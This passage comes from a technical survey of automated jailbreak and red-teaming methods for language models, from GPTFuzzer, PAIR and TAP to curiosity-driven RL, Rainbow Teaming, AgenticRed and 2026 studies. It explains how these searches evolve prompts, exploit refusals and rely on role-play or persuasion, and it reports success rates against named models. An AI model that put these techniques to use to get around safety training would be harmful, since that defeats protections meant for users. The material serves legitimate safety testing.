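2. Have ChatGPT alter it in one of five ways: write another in the same style, combine it with a second template, lengthen it, shorten it or rephrase it.
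3. Put the request in the slot and send the result to the target.
4. Have the judge, a small classifier trained on responses that the team labelled by hand, decide whether the target complied.
5. If it did, add the new template to the pool. If not, discard it.

A program that always picks the template with the best record soon fills the pool with descendants of that one template. GPTFuzzer therefore arranges the pool as a family tree and walks down it from the top, preferring branches that have succeeded often or that it has rarely tried. It sometimes stops partway, which gives an older template another chance, and it gives less credit for successes far down a branch. In a test on Llama-2-7B with 100 requests, at least one of the best five templates found this way jailbroke the model on 87% of the requests, compared with 55% when GPTFuzzer picked templates to rewrite at random.

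At least one of the 77 original templates worked for each of the 100 requests on ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, but for only 54 of them on Llama-2-7B. Yu and colleagues then gave GPTFuzzer up to 500 queries for each of the other 46. It succeeded on 43 when it started from all 77 templates, using 178 queries on average, and on all 46 when it started from the five best, using 22 on average. It succeeded on 21 when it started only from the 47 templates that had never worked on Llama 2, so a few edits can be enough to fix a template that failed on every request.

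The templates also worked on models that the search had not used. The team developed five templates against ChatGPT, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B together, then tried them on 100 new requests. At least one of the five worked for over 90% of the requests on Claude 2 and over 60% on GPT-4.

A GPTFuzzer template works on many requests because it doesn't depend on their content, but this also limits which attacks the search can find. It can't find a framing that suits a question about chemistry but makes no sense for one about fraud. The wording of the request also never changes, so a keyword filter can still catch it, as Yu and colleagues point out. Every template has to fit in one message, which rules out attacks that unfold over several turns. Most of the tactics come from the starting pool. The team found that new templates often shared expressions and structures with the old ones and that new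 patterns of attack were hard to find, so several successful templates may be versions of the same trick.

### PAIR: revising after a refusal

GPTFuzzer uses the target's response only to decide whether to keep a template. But a refusal often explains what the model objected to, and an attacker could use that. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the attacker works on one request at a time:

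1. The attacker receives the request and writes a prompt.
2. The target responds. It receives only this prompt, without any of the earlier attempts.
3. The judge scores the response. A success ends the search.
4. After a failure, the program adds the prompt, the response and the score to the attacker's conversation. The attacker writes a short assessment of what to improve, then a new prompt.

PAIR runs 30 of these conversations, called streams, for each request and allows three tries in each, so it sends at most 90 queries. The attacker's instructions vary by stream, favouring role-play, appeals to logic or appeals to authority.

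With the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna-13B on 88 of 100 requests, Gemini Pro on 73, GPT-3.5 on 51 and GPT-4 on 48. A successful search took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna and 24 on GPT-4. GCG, the white-box method, used about 256,000 queries per request and jailbroke Vicuna on 56. But PAIR succeeded on only four requests against Llama-2-7B, three against Claude 1 and none against Claude 2. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the team chose a cautious judge, which missed 47% of the real jailbreaks in a check on 100 responses that experts had labelled.

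The attacker learned less from refusals than the design suggests. When Chao and colleagues let streams run for up to 12 tries, success was most likely on the first or second, and the attacker has no response to learn from on the first. In streams of more than 50 tries, the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself. PAIR therefore uses many short streams, and much of its success probably comes from starting 30 of them.

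PAIR also relies heavily on role-play. The role-play instructions alone could jailbreak Vicuna on 82 of the 88 requests where PAIR succeeded. A developer who reads PAIR's successes may learn mostly about role-play, which is consistent with PAIR's middling score for variety in the comparison with WildTeaming.

### TAP: several revisions at once

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR so that one prompt can lead to several revisions. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), each round has four steps:

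1. **Branch.** For every prompt it has kept, the attacker writes four revisions, using the history of that prompt.
2. **Prune.** The judge discards any revision that no longer asks for what the original request asked for.
3. **Query.** The target responds to the rest, and the judge scores each response from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. **Prune again.** The program keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and starts the next round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

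With these settings, a TAP search that never succeeds sends at most about 340 queries. PAIR is equivalent to TAP with one revision per prompt and no pruning. The team compared the two methods on 50 requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. The query counts are averages per request.

| Target | PAIR: requests broken | PAIR: queries | TAP: requests broken | TAP: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
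| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

(PAIR's 60% on GPT-4 isn't comparable with the 48% that its own designers reported, because the requests, the attacker, the judge and the version of GPT-4 were all different.)

On the three GPT models, TAP succeeded on more requests than PAIR and used fewer queries. On Claude 3 Opus it used twice as many queries as PAIR, so part of its advantage there may come from trying more often. GPT-4 guided the search and also counted the successes, but the team got similar results when it labelled the responses by hand.

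Mehrotra and colleagues then removed parts of the method, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the weaker search 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any attempt worked. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4 and the success rate fell to 72%. The program keeps only ten prompts per round, so if the attacker drifts towards harmless questions, those can fill all ten places and leave no room for on-topic prompts.

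### Search as planning

TAP deletes a prompt once it drops out of the top ten, so TAP cannot return to a line of attack that starts badly. *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the search as a planning problem. Its system, BRT, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games.

In BRT's search, each state is a prompt, like a position in a board game, and each move is an instruction for rewriting that prompt. The search starts from the plain request. GPT-4 wrote the instructions by combining styles from three opposed pairs: concise or redundant, coherent or fragmented, precise or ambiguous. A small open model, Mistral-7B, follows the instruction to produce the next state. Chen and colleagues call it a "world model" because it predicts the state that follows a move.

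Each round begins at the plain request and follows the tree downwards. At every fork, the program takes the branch i with the highest value of

W<sub>i</sub>/N<sub>i</sub> + C √(2 ln N<sub>p</sub> / N<sub>i</sub>)

W<sub>i</sub> is the total reward the branch has earned, N<sub>i</sub> is the number of times the program has visited it, and N<sub>p</sub> is the number of visits to the fork. The first term is the branch's average reward. The second is a bonus, weighted by the constant C, for branches the program has rarely tried.

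Suppose that C is 1 and that the program has visited a fork 20 times. Branch A has an average reward of 0.4 over 10 visits, so its value is 0.4 + 0.77 = 1.17. Branch B has an average reward of 0.1 over two visits, so its value is 0.1 + 1.73 = 1.83, and the program takes B. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so if its average stays at 0.1, the program goes back to A once B has six visits.

At the end of the branch, Mistral writes new prompts, the judge assesses them, and the program adds the resulting reward to every state on the path back to the start. A successful attack earns 1 point plus a bonus for severity, and a failure loses 1 point. The program also gives small rewards for coherent prompts and for states it hasn't visited before, and deducts 0.1 for each step away from the plain request.

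Searching a tree is pointless if every move leads to much the same prompt. The team therefore fine-tuned Mistral beforehand, which makes BRT an exception among the methods in this section. The training maximises

I(Y; A | X) + α B(Y)

where X is the text to respond to, A the move and Y the output. I is the conditional mutual information, which is high when one can tell from the output which move produced it. B measures how varied the outputs are, and α is its weight. Neither term depends on whether an attack works, so the model learns to follow rewriting instructions distinctly and gets no direct practice at jailbreaking.

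The team tested BRT on requests from HarmBench. The table shows the share that each method broke.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | BRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 65.6% | 67.5% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.0% | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 37.5% | 45.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 44.1% | 54.0% | 57.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.7% |

BRT leads by a wide margin on the two open models and by a small margin on the commercial ones, except GPT-4 Turbo, where TAP is slightly ahead. BRT also needed fewer queries on Vicuna-7B, averaging 14.1 against 16.8 for TAP and 20.7 for PAIR.

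It isn't clear that the planning explains BRT's success rate. Without the fine-tuning, BRT succeeded on 51.8% of the requests on Vicuna-7B, fewer than either PAIR or TAP. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tree search is essential because the success rate fell to 0.0% when they removed it, but plain requests worked 20% of the time on the same model. The version without the search was therefore probably not working properly, so this result doesn't show how much the search adds. A fairer test would run TAP with the fine-tuned Mistral.

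### Personas and strategy cards

In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)*, Morasso, Halimi and colleagues (2026) left TAP's search almost unchanged and varied what the attacker is told. For each request, one language model invents six personas, each with an age, an education, interests and a life story. A second model restates the request for each persona as something that persona might want. The program then gives each persona two "strategy cards" (short descriptions of tactics, with examples) and runs six TAP searches in parallel until one succeeds.

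The target was GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the 50 requests were the ones from the original TAP experiment.

| Attacker | TAP: requests broken | TAP: queries | PCAP: requests broken | PCAP: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 56 | 97.3% | 90 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 37 | 98.7% | 169 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 69 | 98.0% | 136 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 30 | 100.0% | 88 |

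TAP's success rate depended heavily on the attacker model, and larger attackers weren't always better. Granite with 8 billion parameters did far better than Llama with 70 billion. The choice of attacker mattered much less with PCAP, but PCAP needed more queries. GPT-OSS 120B was both the target and the judge, which is a weakness of the experiment. A person who checked a subset of its verdicts agreed with them at a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

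With Llama as the attacker, adding only the cards raised the success rate by about 35 percentage points, nearly as much as the full method. Adding only the personas brought the larger gain in successful prompts, about 1.4 more per request. The cards may therefore be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a model can be made to comply with a request, while the personas help to collect varied material for safety tuning.

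PCAP's working prompts also used a wider range of tactics. TAP relied heavily on role-play, as PAIR had in 2023. Role-play typically made up 30% to 50% of PCAP's working prompts, and fictional worlds, historical settings and persuasion made up much of the rest. Morasso and colleagues measured how far each method's mix was from an even spread over all the tactics, with 0 being perfectly even. TAP averaged 6.38 and PCAP 1.87. Some working prompts matched none of the listed tactics, and others combined several.

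A filter that discards near-duplicate prompts before they reach the target eliminates some of the extra queries. With Llama as the attacker, it cut the queries from 90 to 62 and left the success rate at 94.6%. With Granite 3.3 8B, however, PCAP with the filter succeeded on 87.3% of the requests using 96 queries, while plain TAP succeeded on 88.7% using 37. If an attacker already does well without personas, adding them may not be worth the extra queries unless the tester wants variety.

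### Three Claude models in 2026

The largest recent test of these methods comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. There were four families of attack:

- **TAP**, with up to three rounds, three revisions per prompt and four prompts kept.
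- **PAIR**, with eight streams of up to 12 tries.
- **One-shot persuasion**, in which the attacker rewrites the request once, using a persuasion technique, and never sees a response.
- **Fixed disguises**, in which a program applies one of six standard changes, such as an encoding, a cipher or a well-known role-play frame.

A fast judge guided the searches. Five models from five companies then reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four of them rated the response harmful. (The first version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), covered two models and used three judges. One of the three had confirmed nearly everything put to it, so the figures from that version are out of date.)

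| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

These rates are far below the 60% that TAP reached on Claude 3 Opus, but each TAP search could send at most 24 prompts, compared with about 340 in the original experiment. The panel was also stricter than a single judge. Not all models have become this resistant. In the PCAP experiment, also from 2026, TAP was allowed ten rounds and succeeded on up to 94% of requests to GPT-OSS 120B.

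Fixed disguises almost always failed, with the panel confirming 97 successes in nearly 94,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The comparison with TAP is a little unfair, because a whole TAP search counts as one attempt while each of the six disguises counts separately. But even if every confirmed success was on a different request, the disguises broke only 1.0% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. The role-play disguises resemble the templates that GPTFuzzer started from, which had worked on every request on ChatGPT in 2023. Franco didn't test templates that a model keeps rewriting, so the result shows only that fixed ones rarely work on these models.

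Most of the remaining successes came from two adaptive search methods, TAP and PAIR, which produced 1,000 of the 1,315 confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 (76%) and 570 of the 620 on Fable 5 (92%). As in 2023, the successes came early. On both Fable models, slightly more than half of TAP's successes came in the first round, before the attacker had read any response. Some of the advantage over one-shot persuasion must therefore come from making several attempts rather than from learning from refusals.

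On Fable 5.1, by contrast, one-prompt persuasion without feedback did almost as well as a full tree search, and accounts for 597 of the 1,282 confirmed successes. Franco takes this as a real step backwards from Fable 5. But the attacker changed too, from Qwen3-32B for the first two models to the newer Qwen3.8-27B for Fable 5.1. Both attackers had their safety training removed. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of all the methods about equally, whereas persuasion's rate rose 18-fold and TAP's less than doubled. However, an attacker that writes better might well help persuasion most, because one-shot persuasion can't revise a weak first draft as TAP can. Nobody has run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question. The study presents the direction of the change as better supported than its size.

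Fable 5's rate is low partly because it often gave no answer. In the TAP and persuasion tests, it returned some text in 56.1% of attempts, versus 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. If only those attempts count, TAP's rates are closer together, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The persuasion rates remain further apart, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% in the same order. These adjusted rates should be compared with care, because the three models didn't answer the same prompts. Empty responses may also have come from a filter rather than the model, because Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Fable 5 to block dangerous cybersecurity uses. The study did not simulate the filters and monitoring of a finished product, which would probably lower the rates further.

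The models' ranking also depends on the subject of the request. With TAP and persuasion attacks combined, cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.2% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.3% on Fable 5 and 1.2% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was the weakest on requests about crime and economic harm, at 13.5%. Fable 5 was the most resistant overall but the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Although Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on most subjects, it did better against TAP on child-safety requests, which succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 10.2% on Fable 5.

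## Rewarding novelty and keeping archives of attacks, from 2024

PAIR and TAP relied on role-play, and the reinforcement-learned attacker of 2022 kept generating questions about invisibility. In 2024 researchers tried two ways to stop an attacker from repeating itself. One gives the attacker extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones. The other keeps an archive with a separate place for each kind of attack, so that a prompt competes only with others of its kind.

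### Why one prompt is enough

Suppose an attacker writes prompt x with probability p(x), and the judge scores it r(x). The attacker's expected reward is the sum of p(x)r(x) over all prompts. Moving probability from any other prompt to the highest-scoring one raises the sum, so the attacker with the highest expected reward writes only that prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes this point about language models in general. It treats this collapse onto a single output as a separate problem from flawed rewards and poor exploration, so a perfect judge would not prevent it.

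If a thousand prompts tie for the best score, the attacker's expected score is the same however it divides its probability among them. An even split tends not to last, because training raises the probability of whichever successful prompts the attacker happened to write. The attacker then writes those prompts more often, and training raises their probability again. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a version of this for two common algorithms in a simplified setting, where a model chooses among a fixed set of options. If the training steps are small enough and there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model ends up with all its probability on one option.

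With the penalty, the best attacker writes each prompt with probability proportional to

reference probability × e<sup>r(x)/λ</sup>

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Take two prompts that are equally likely under the reference model and that score 0.96 and 0.83. At λ = 0.05 the first becomes about 13 times as probable as the second, and at λ = 0.01 about 440,000 times. A weak penalty therefore turns a trivial difference in score into near-certainty. A strong one keeps the attacker close to a reference model that may be bad at attacking. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds the same trade-off outside red teaming: the penalty preserves variety if the starting model is reasonably capable, at some cost in training accuracy.

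(Other researchers have changed the goal itself, to sampling prompts in proportion to their reward, or have trained an attacker against many defenders.)

### Paying for unfamiliar prompts

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* borrows its remedy from research on exploration, in which a program earns extra reward for reaching situations it has not met before. For a prompt x that draws the response y, the attacker's objective is

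R(y) − β KL(attacker ‖ reference) − λ<sub>E</sub> log π(x) + λ<sub>1</sub>B<sub>wording</sub>(x) + λ<sub>2</sub>B<sub>meaning</sub>(x)

R(y) is the judge's toxicity score, π(x) is the probability that the attacker gave to the prompt, and the β and λ terms are weights. The first two terms are the usual ones, and the other three are new:

- **The entropy bonus**, −log π(x), is larger for prompts that the attacker seldom writes, so it pushes the attacker to be more random.
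- **B<sub>wording</sub>** is the negative of the prompt's Self-BLEU score against the prompts the attacker wrote earlier in training.
- **B<sub>meaning</sub>** is the negative of the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the embeddings of those earlier prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and lower for unlike ones.

The entropy bonus doesn't take past prompts into account, so an attacker could keep earning it by choosing at random among the same ten prompts. The other two terms compare each prompt with a record of past ones, so repeating a prompt lowers its reward.

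The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. In the first test, it added a few words to the start of a film review, and the target, also GPT-2, continued the text. The curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning, with much more varied prompts. Against two models tuned to follow instructions, one based on GPT-2 and the other Dolly-v2-7B, it also drew more toxic replies than the other methods. The team suggests this is because successful prompts are harder to find on such models, so an attacker that explores finds more of them.

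Simpler changes were less effective. As in 2022, raising the penalty's weight made the prompts more varied but less successful, and no weight the team tried achieved both variety and success. Making the attacker's sampling more random (a temperature of 2.0 instead of 0.7) helped, but much less than the novelty rewards did. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased the variety of meaning and left the variety of wording unchanged. Rewarding new wording increased both, and all three terms together gave the most variety.

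The best-known result is the weakest. The team attacked Llama-2-7B-chat, which had given no toxic responses in an earlier test by its developer, and found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier labeled toxic. But this experiment produced the reply about cats and friendship that the classifier mislabeled, and rewarding novelty does not correct such errors. The four examples in the paper's main table are no more abusive than that reply. In one, the model denies that college football is a real activity.

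### When the history grows long

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found a flaw in the reward for prompts with new meanings. The reward averages comparisons between a prompt and every earlier prompt, so each new entry affects the average less as the history grows.

Suppose the history holds 1,000 prompts and the attacker finds an unusual one, whose average similarity to them is 0.2. If the attacker writes the same prompt again, the average rises only to 201/1,001, or 0.2008. With sixteen copies in the history, it is only 0.213. The attacker can therefore keep repeating the prompt and collect almost the full novelty reward each time. In general, Zhao and colleagues show that if an attacker repeats itself almost exactly after t prompts, its novelty reward can fall by at most about 2/(t + 1).

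Their remedy is to compare each prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. Once the attacker has written the unusual prompt 16 times, all of its neighbours are copies, so the average similarity is 1 and the reward is at its minimum, regardless of how many prompts the history holds.

DiveR-CT also sets a threshold for the average toxicity score instead of maximising it. A developer has little reason to prefer a reply that scores 0.96 to one that scores 0.83, and the classifier may have ranked them wrongly. The training program increases the weight on toxicity when a batch of prompts scores below the threshold and reduces it when a batch scores above, which leaves the attacker freer to vary its prompts. A second threshold keeps the prompts readable.

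The team compared the methods on a small GPT-2 chatbot. Attack success rate is the share of prompts that drew a reply with a toxicity score above 0.5. Variety of wording is 1 minus Self-BLEU, and variety of meaning is the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the prompts' embeddings. Both variety scores cover only successful prompts, and higher scores mean more variety.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
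|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Curiosity-driven, default weight on toxicity | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| Curiosity-driven, lower weight | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 |
| Curiosity-driven, lowest weight | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 |

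Most of the improvement comes from rewarding novelty at all. Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded most often but wrote nearly the same prompt every time. The curiosity-driven attacker's success rate was less than two points lower, and its prompts were far more varied. DiveR-CT added considerable variety in wording at the highest success rate, and less elsewhere. Its success rate also follows the threshold closely, while the curiosity-driven method needs a new weight for each target. When Zhao and colleagues kept the default weight and attacked Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate dropped sharply.

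The evidence for the nearest-neighbour rule is mixed. Adding it to the curiosity-driven method raised variety of meaning from 0.355 to 0.387 at a similar success rate. But when the team removed it from DiveR-CT, so that the reward again covered the whole history, variety of meaning also rose, from 0.391 to 0.411, while variety of wording fell from 0.834 to 0.792. The rise after removal is unsurprising, since the whole-history reward is nearly the same as the measure of variety of meaning. These runs lasted 2,000 training steps, and the fading that the team derived should matter more in longer runs.

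Safety tuning on DiveR-CT's prompts also made the chatbot more resistant to three outside collections of attacks than tuning on prompts from either of the other attackers did. A novelty reward can lead an attacker only to failures that its judge can detect, and with a judge that covered more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT found attacks related to cybersecurity that it had not found before.

### A grid with one prompt in each cell

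*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) produces varied attacks without training the attacker, by keeping an archive of prompts in a grid. Each row is a risk category, such as fraud, and each column is a tactic, such as role-play. With ten of each, the grid has 100 cells, and each cell holds the best prompt found so far for its combination. The method comes from MAP-Elites, a 2015 search algorithm that keeps the best solution of each type rather than only the best overall.

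Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a prompt at random from the archive, and a different cell as its destination. It favours cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. The attacker, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new tactic.
3. The program discards the result if it shares too many runs of words with the original, which happened to about 24% of them.
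4. The target responds.
5. The judge, also Llama 2 70B, compares this response with the one that the destination cell's current prompt drew. The prompt behind the more harmful response keeps the cell.

The judge compares two responses because a score on a fixed scale has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher. The team also expected comparisons to be harder to exploit than scores.

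After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, according to GPT-4. The search did worse when the attacker wrote each prompt from scratch. It also did worse when the attacker could rewrite a prompt only within the same cell, so attacks on one subject helped it find attacks on others.

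### What a full grid leaves out

Suppose a developer chooses two risk categories and three tactics, which makes six cells. The search starts with a working role-play prompt about fraud. The attacker rewrites it to be about violence, which fills a second cell, then recasts both prompts with the other two tactics. Soon all six cells have a working prompt.

| | Role-play | Misspelling | False authority | Translation (not chosen) |
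|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | works | works | works | not searched |
| Violence | works | works | works | not searched |
| Privacy (not chosen) | not searched | not searched | not searched | not searched |

Coverage is six cells out of six, or 100%. If the developer adds a column for translation, coverage falls to six out of eight, or 75%. Adding a row for privacy as well lowers it to six out of twelve, or 50%. Coverage falls because the developer's list has grown, even though the target is the same. Zhao and colleagues raise a related objection, that the archive depends on people to design its categories.

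A full cell is also weak evidence about the rest of its category. In the case of fraud, it means only that one request about fraud worked, and the attacker was free to choose which. When Samvelyan and colleagues gave the method 100 specific harmful requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, with ten prompts for each, it got Llama 2-chat 7B to comply with 7 of them according to the benchmark's own judge, or 41 according to another judge, Llama Guard. Both results are far below 92%, even though a prompt counted as successful if any of four responses to it did. PAIR, with the same attacker, succeeded on 1 and 11 requests, respectively.

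Finally, different cells can hold the same trick. For example, a role-play prompt with a few spelling mistakes fits two columns of the table. When the team removed the similarity check in step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became more alike (Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79). The search had copied effective prompts from cell to cell, and a grid filled this way can contain mostly one attack.

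Testing a safety-tuned model on a fixed set of prompts can miss many of its weaknesses. The team produced 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model on 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. The attacks' success rate on those three fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the team ran the whole search again on the tuned model, 39% of the new archive's prompts worked. The 0.3% figure was badly misleading because the three held-back archives resembled the training material, since the same search had produced them against the same model. The new search could adapt to the tuned model. The fall from 92% to 39% under renewed attack is still a real improvement, and scores on two general tests of ability dropped by less than a point.

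Archived attacks can also work on other models, though success rates vary widely. Prompts found against Llama 2 worked 57% of the time on Llama 3 and 48% on GPT-4o, while those found against Mistral worked 1% of the time on Llama 2.

### Evolving the attacking program

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) keeps an archive of whole attacking systems. Each is a program that takes a harmful request, has an attacker model write prompts, sends them to the target, consults the judge, and decides what to try next. People wrote PAIR, which is a program of this kind, but in AgenticRed the language model GPT-5 writes the programs.

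The archive starts with two systems based on earlier research. In each of ten generations, GPT-5 reads the archive and writes three new programs. AgenticRed tests each on 16 requests from HarmBench, tests the best of the three on 50, and adds that one to the archive with its score. A record of failed prompts stops later programs from trying them again. AgenticRed doesn't use a grid, and in the main experiments it selects programs only by their success.

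The team ran the search three times, with Mixtral 8x7B attacking Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and Qwen3-8B attacking a copy of itself. The resulting systems broke 96%, 98% and 100% of the requests, respectively. On Llama-2-7B, the better of the two starting systems scored 46 points lower. A request counts as broken if any prompt tried succeeds, and the program is allowed to check each result with the judge as it runs and stop at the first success.

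The same judge, HarmBench's classifier, guided the search and counted these successes. To check it, Yuan and colleagues had five people review 200 responses, and a majority vote confirmed 138 of the 151 that the judge had marked as successes. They also used a second judge, StrongREJECT, which measures how useful a harmful response is. Its average scores on the three targets were 0.58, 0.59 and 0.85. So most of the successes are genuine, but many of the responses from the two Llama models were probably less useful than success rates of 96% and 98% suggest.

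The team then used two of the systems, unchanged, on commercial models and requests that the search had not seen.

| Target | Evolved on Qwen3-8B: requests broken | Queries per success | Evolved on Llama-2-7B: requests broken | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96% | 20 | 100% | 46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70% | 52 | 100% | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 85 | 88% | 221 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 54% | 55 | 60% | 957 |
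| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 53 | 48% | 736 |

The system evolved on the more resistant Llama-2-7B succeeded on more requests against every target but needed many more queries. On Claude Haiku 4.5, its success rate was four points higher, but it used about 14 times as many queries per success. X-Teaming, an earlier system designed by people, reached success rates of 95.5% on GPT-5.1, 47.5% on Haiku 4.5 and 67.9% on Sonnet 3.5. Those figures come from a different paper, so small differences mean little, but the evolved programs seem about level with the best hand-designed system on several targets and ahead on a few.

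AgenticRed also depended on what people had already discovered. When Yuan and colleagues removed the better starting system, the search stopped improving after the second generation. When they replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1, the search barely improved on the starting archive.

Mode collapse returned, this time in the design of the attack programs. In the run against Llama-2-7B, all ten generations used attack templates and recombined successful prompts, and eight added text meant to suppress refusals. The team attributes this to GPT-5's training on published red-teaming research, which leads it back to the same designs. They also tried a version of the search that, much like DiveR-CT, favours programs whose successful prompts are far from their nearest neighbours among earlier successes. The prompts grew steadily more varied over the generations, but this method doesn't directly reward new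 designs.

### The narrowing measured in November 2026

Mode collapse still occurs. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it in ordinary chatbots too, where training for reward alone makes good answers repetitive. Tava (2026) tracked it update by update in an attacker in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*.

The training algorithm was group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many recent attackers use. The attacker writes a group of prompts for one request, here 16, and each prompt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each prompt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that prompt. If four of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7,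 and each failure about −0.6. All successes score the same, so if three of the four are near-copies, training reinforces their shared pattern three times and the fourth prompt's pattern once.

The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, trained against Phi-4-mini, which was also training and learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. After each of 24 updates, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 requests it had not trained on, and Tava measured the average distance between prompts for the same request. Success rates are for attacks on the original Phi-4-mini, before this training.

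| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, before → after | 0.221 → 0.143 | 0.228 → 0.137 | 0.235 → 0.143 |
| Requests broken by the first prompt | 4% → 73% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 81% |
| Requests broken by any of eight | 15% → 100% | 23% → 100% | 19% → 100% |

All three attackers lost a little under 40% of their spread while becoming much more successful. In two runs the spread first grew, to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value, so a tester who had stopped early would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

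Part of the fall occurred because the prompts grew longer, to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, the fall was about 30%.

Hypothetical framing, such as setting the request in a story, also became more common, rising from 14% of the successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. It accounted for 79% of the final successes in the first run but 32% in the third, where three other tactics were close behind and none dominated. Yet the average distance fell by nearly the same amount in both runs, so it doesn't measure how many tactics an attacker still uses. The tactic labels are rough because a program assigned them by matching embeddings and nobody checked them by hand.

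Tava ended the runs after 12 rounds, partly because of budget and after seeing that the spread had fallen, so the final figures may slightly overstate how far it fell. The study shows that an attacker's range of attacks narrows under this kind of training. Because it has no run against a fixed opponent, it doesn't show whether training the two models together makes the narrowing better or worse.

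### Rewarding tactics instead of distance

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, question using embedding distance to measure variety. They used known tactics to write attacks on 50 requests, then compared the attacks' embeddings. With one embedding model and one list of tactics, prompts with the same request and tactic had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the tactic lowered it to 0.65, and changing only the request lowered it to 0.35. Another embedding model and another list gave the same pattern.

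This is a problem for the novelty rewards of 2024 because those attackers choose their own subjects, so the easiest way to earn the reward is to change the subject and keep the same tactic. Tava avoids this by comparing only prompts for the same request, but the distances are then small. In measurements by Song and colleagues, changing the tactic shifts the similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, about as much as the entire fall of 0.08 to 0.09 that Tava observed with a different embedding model.

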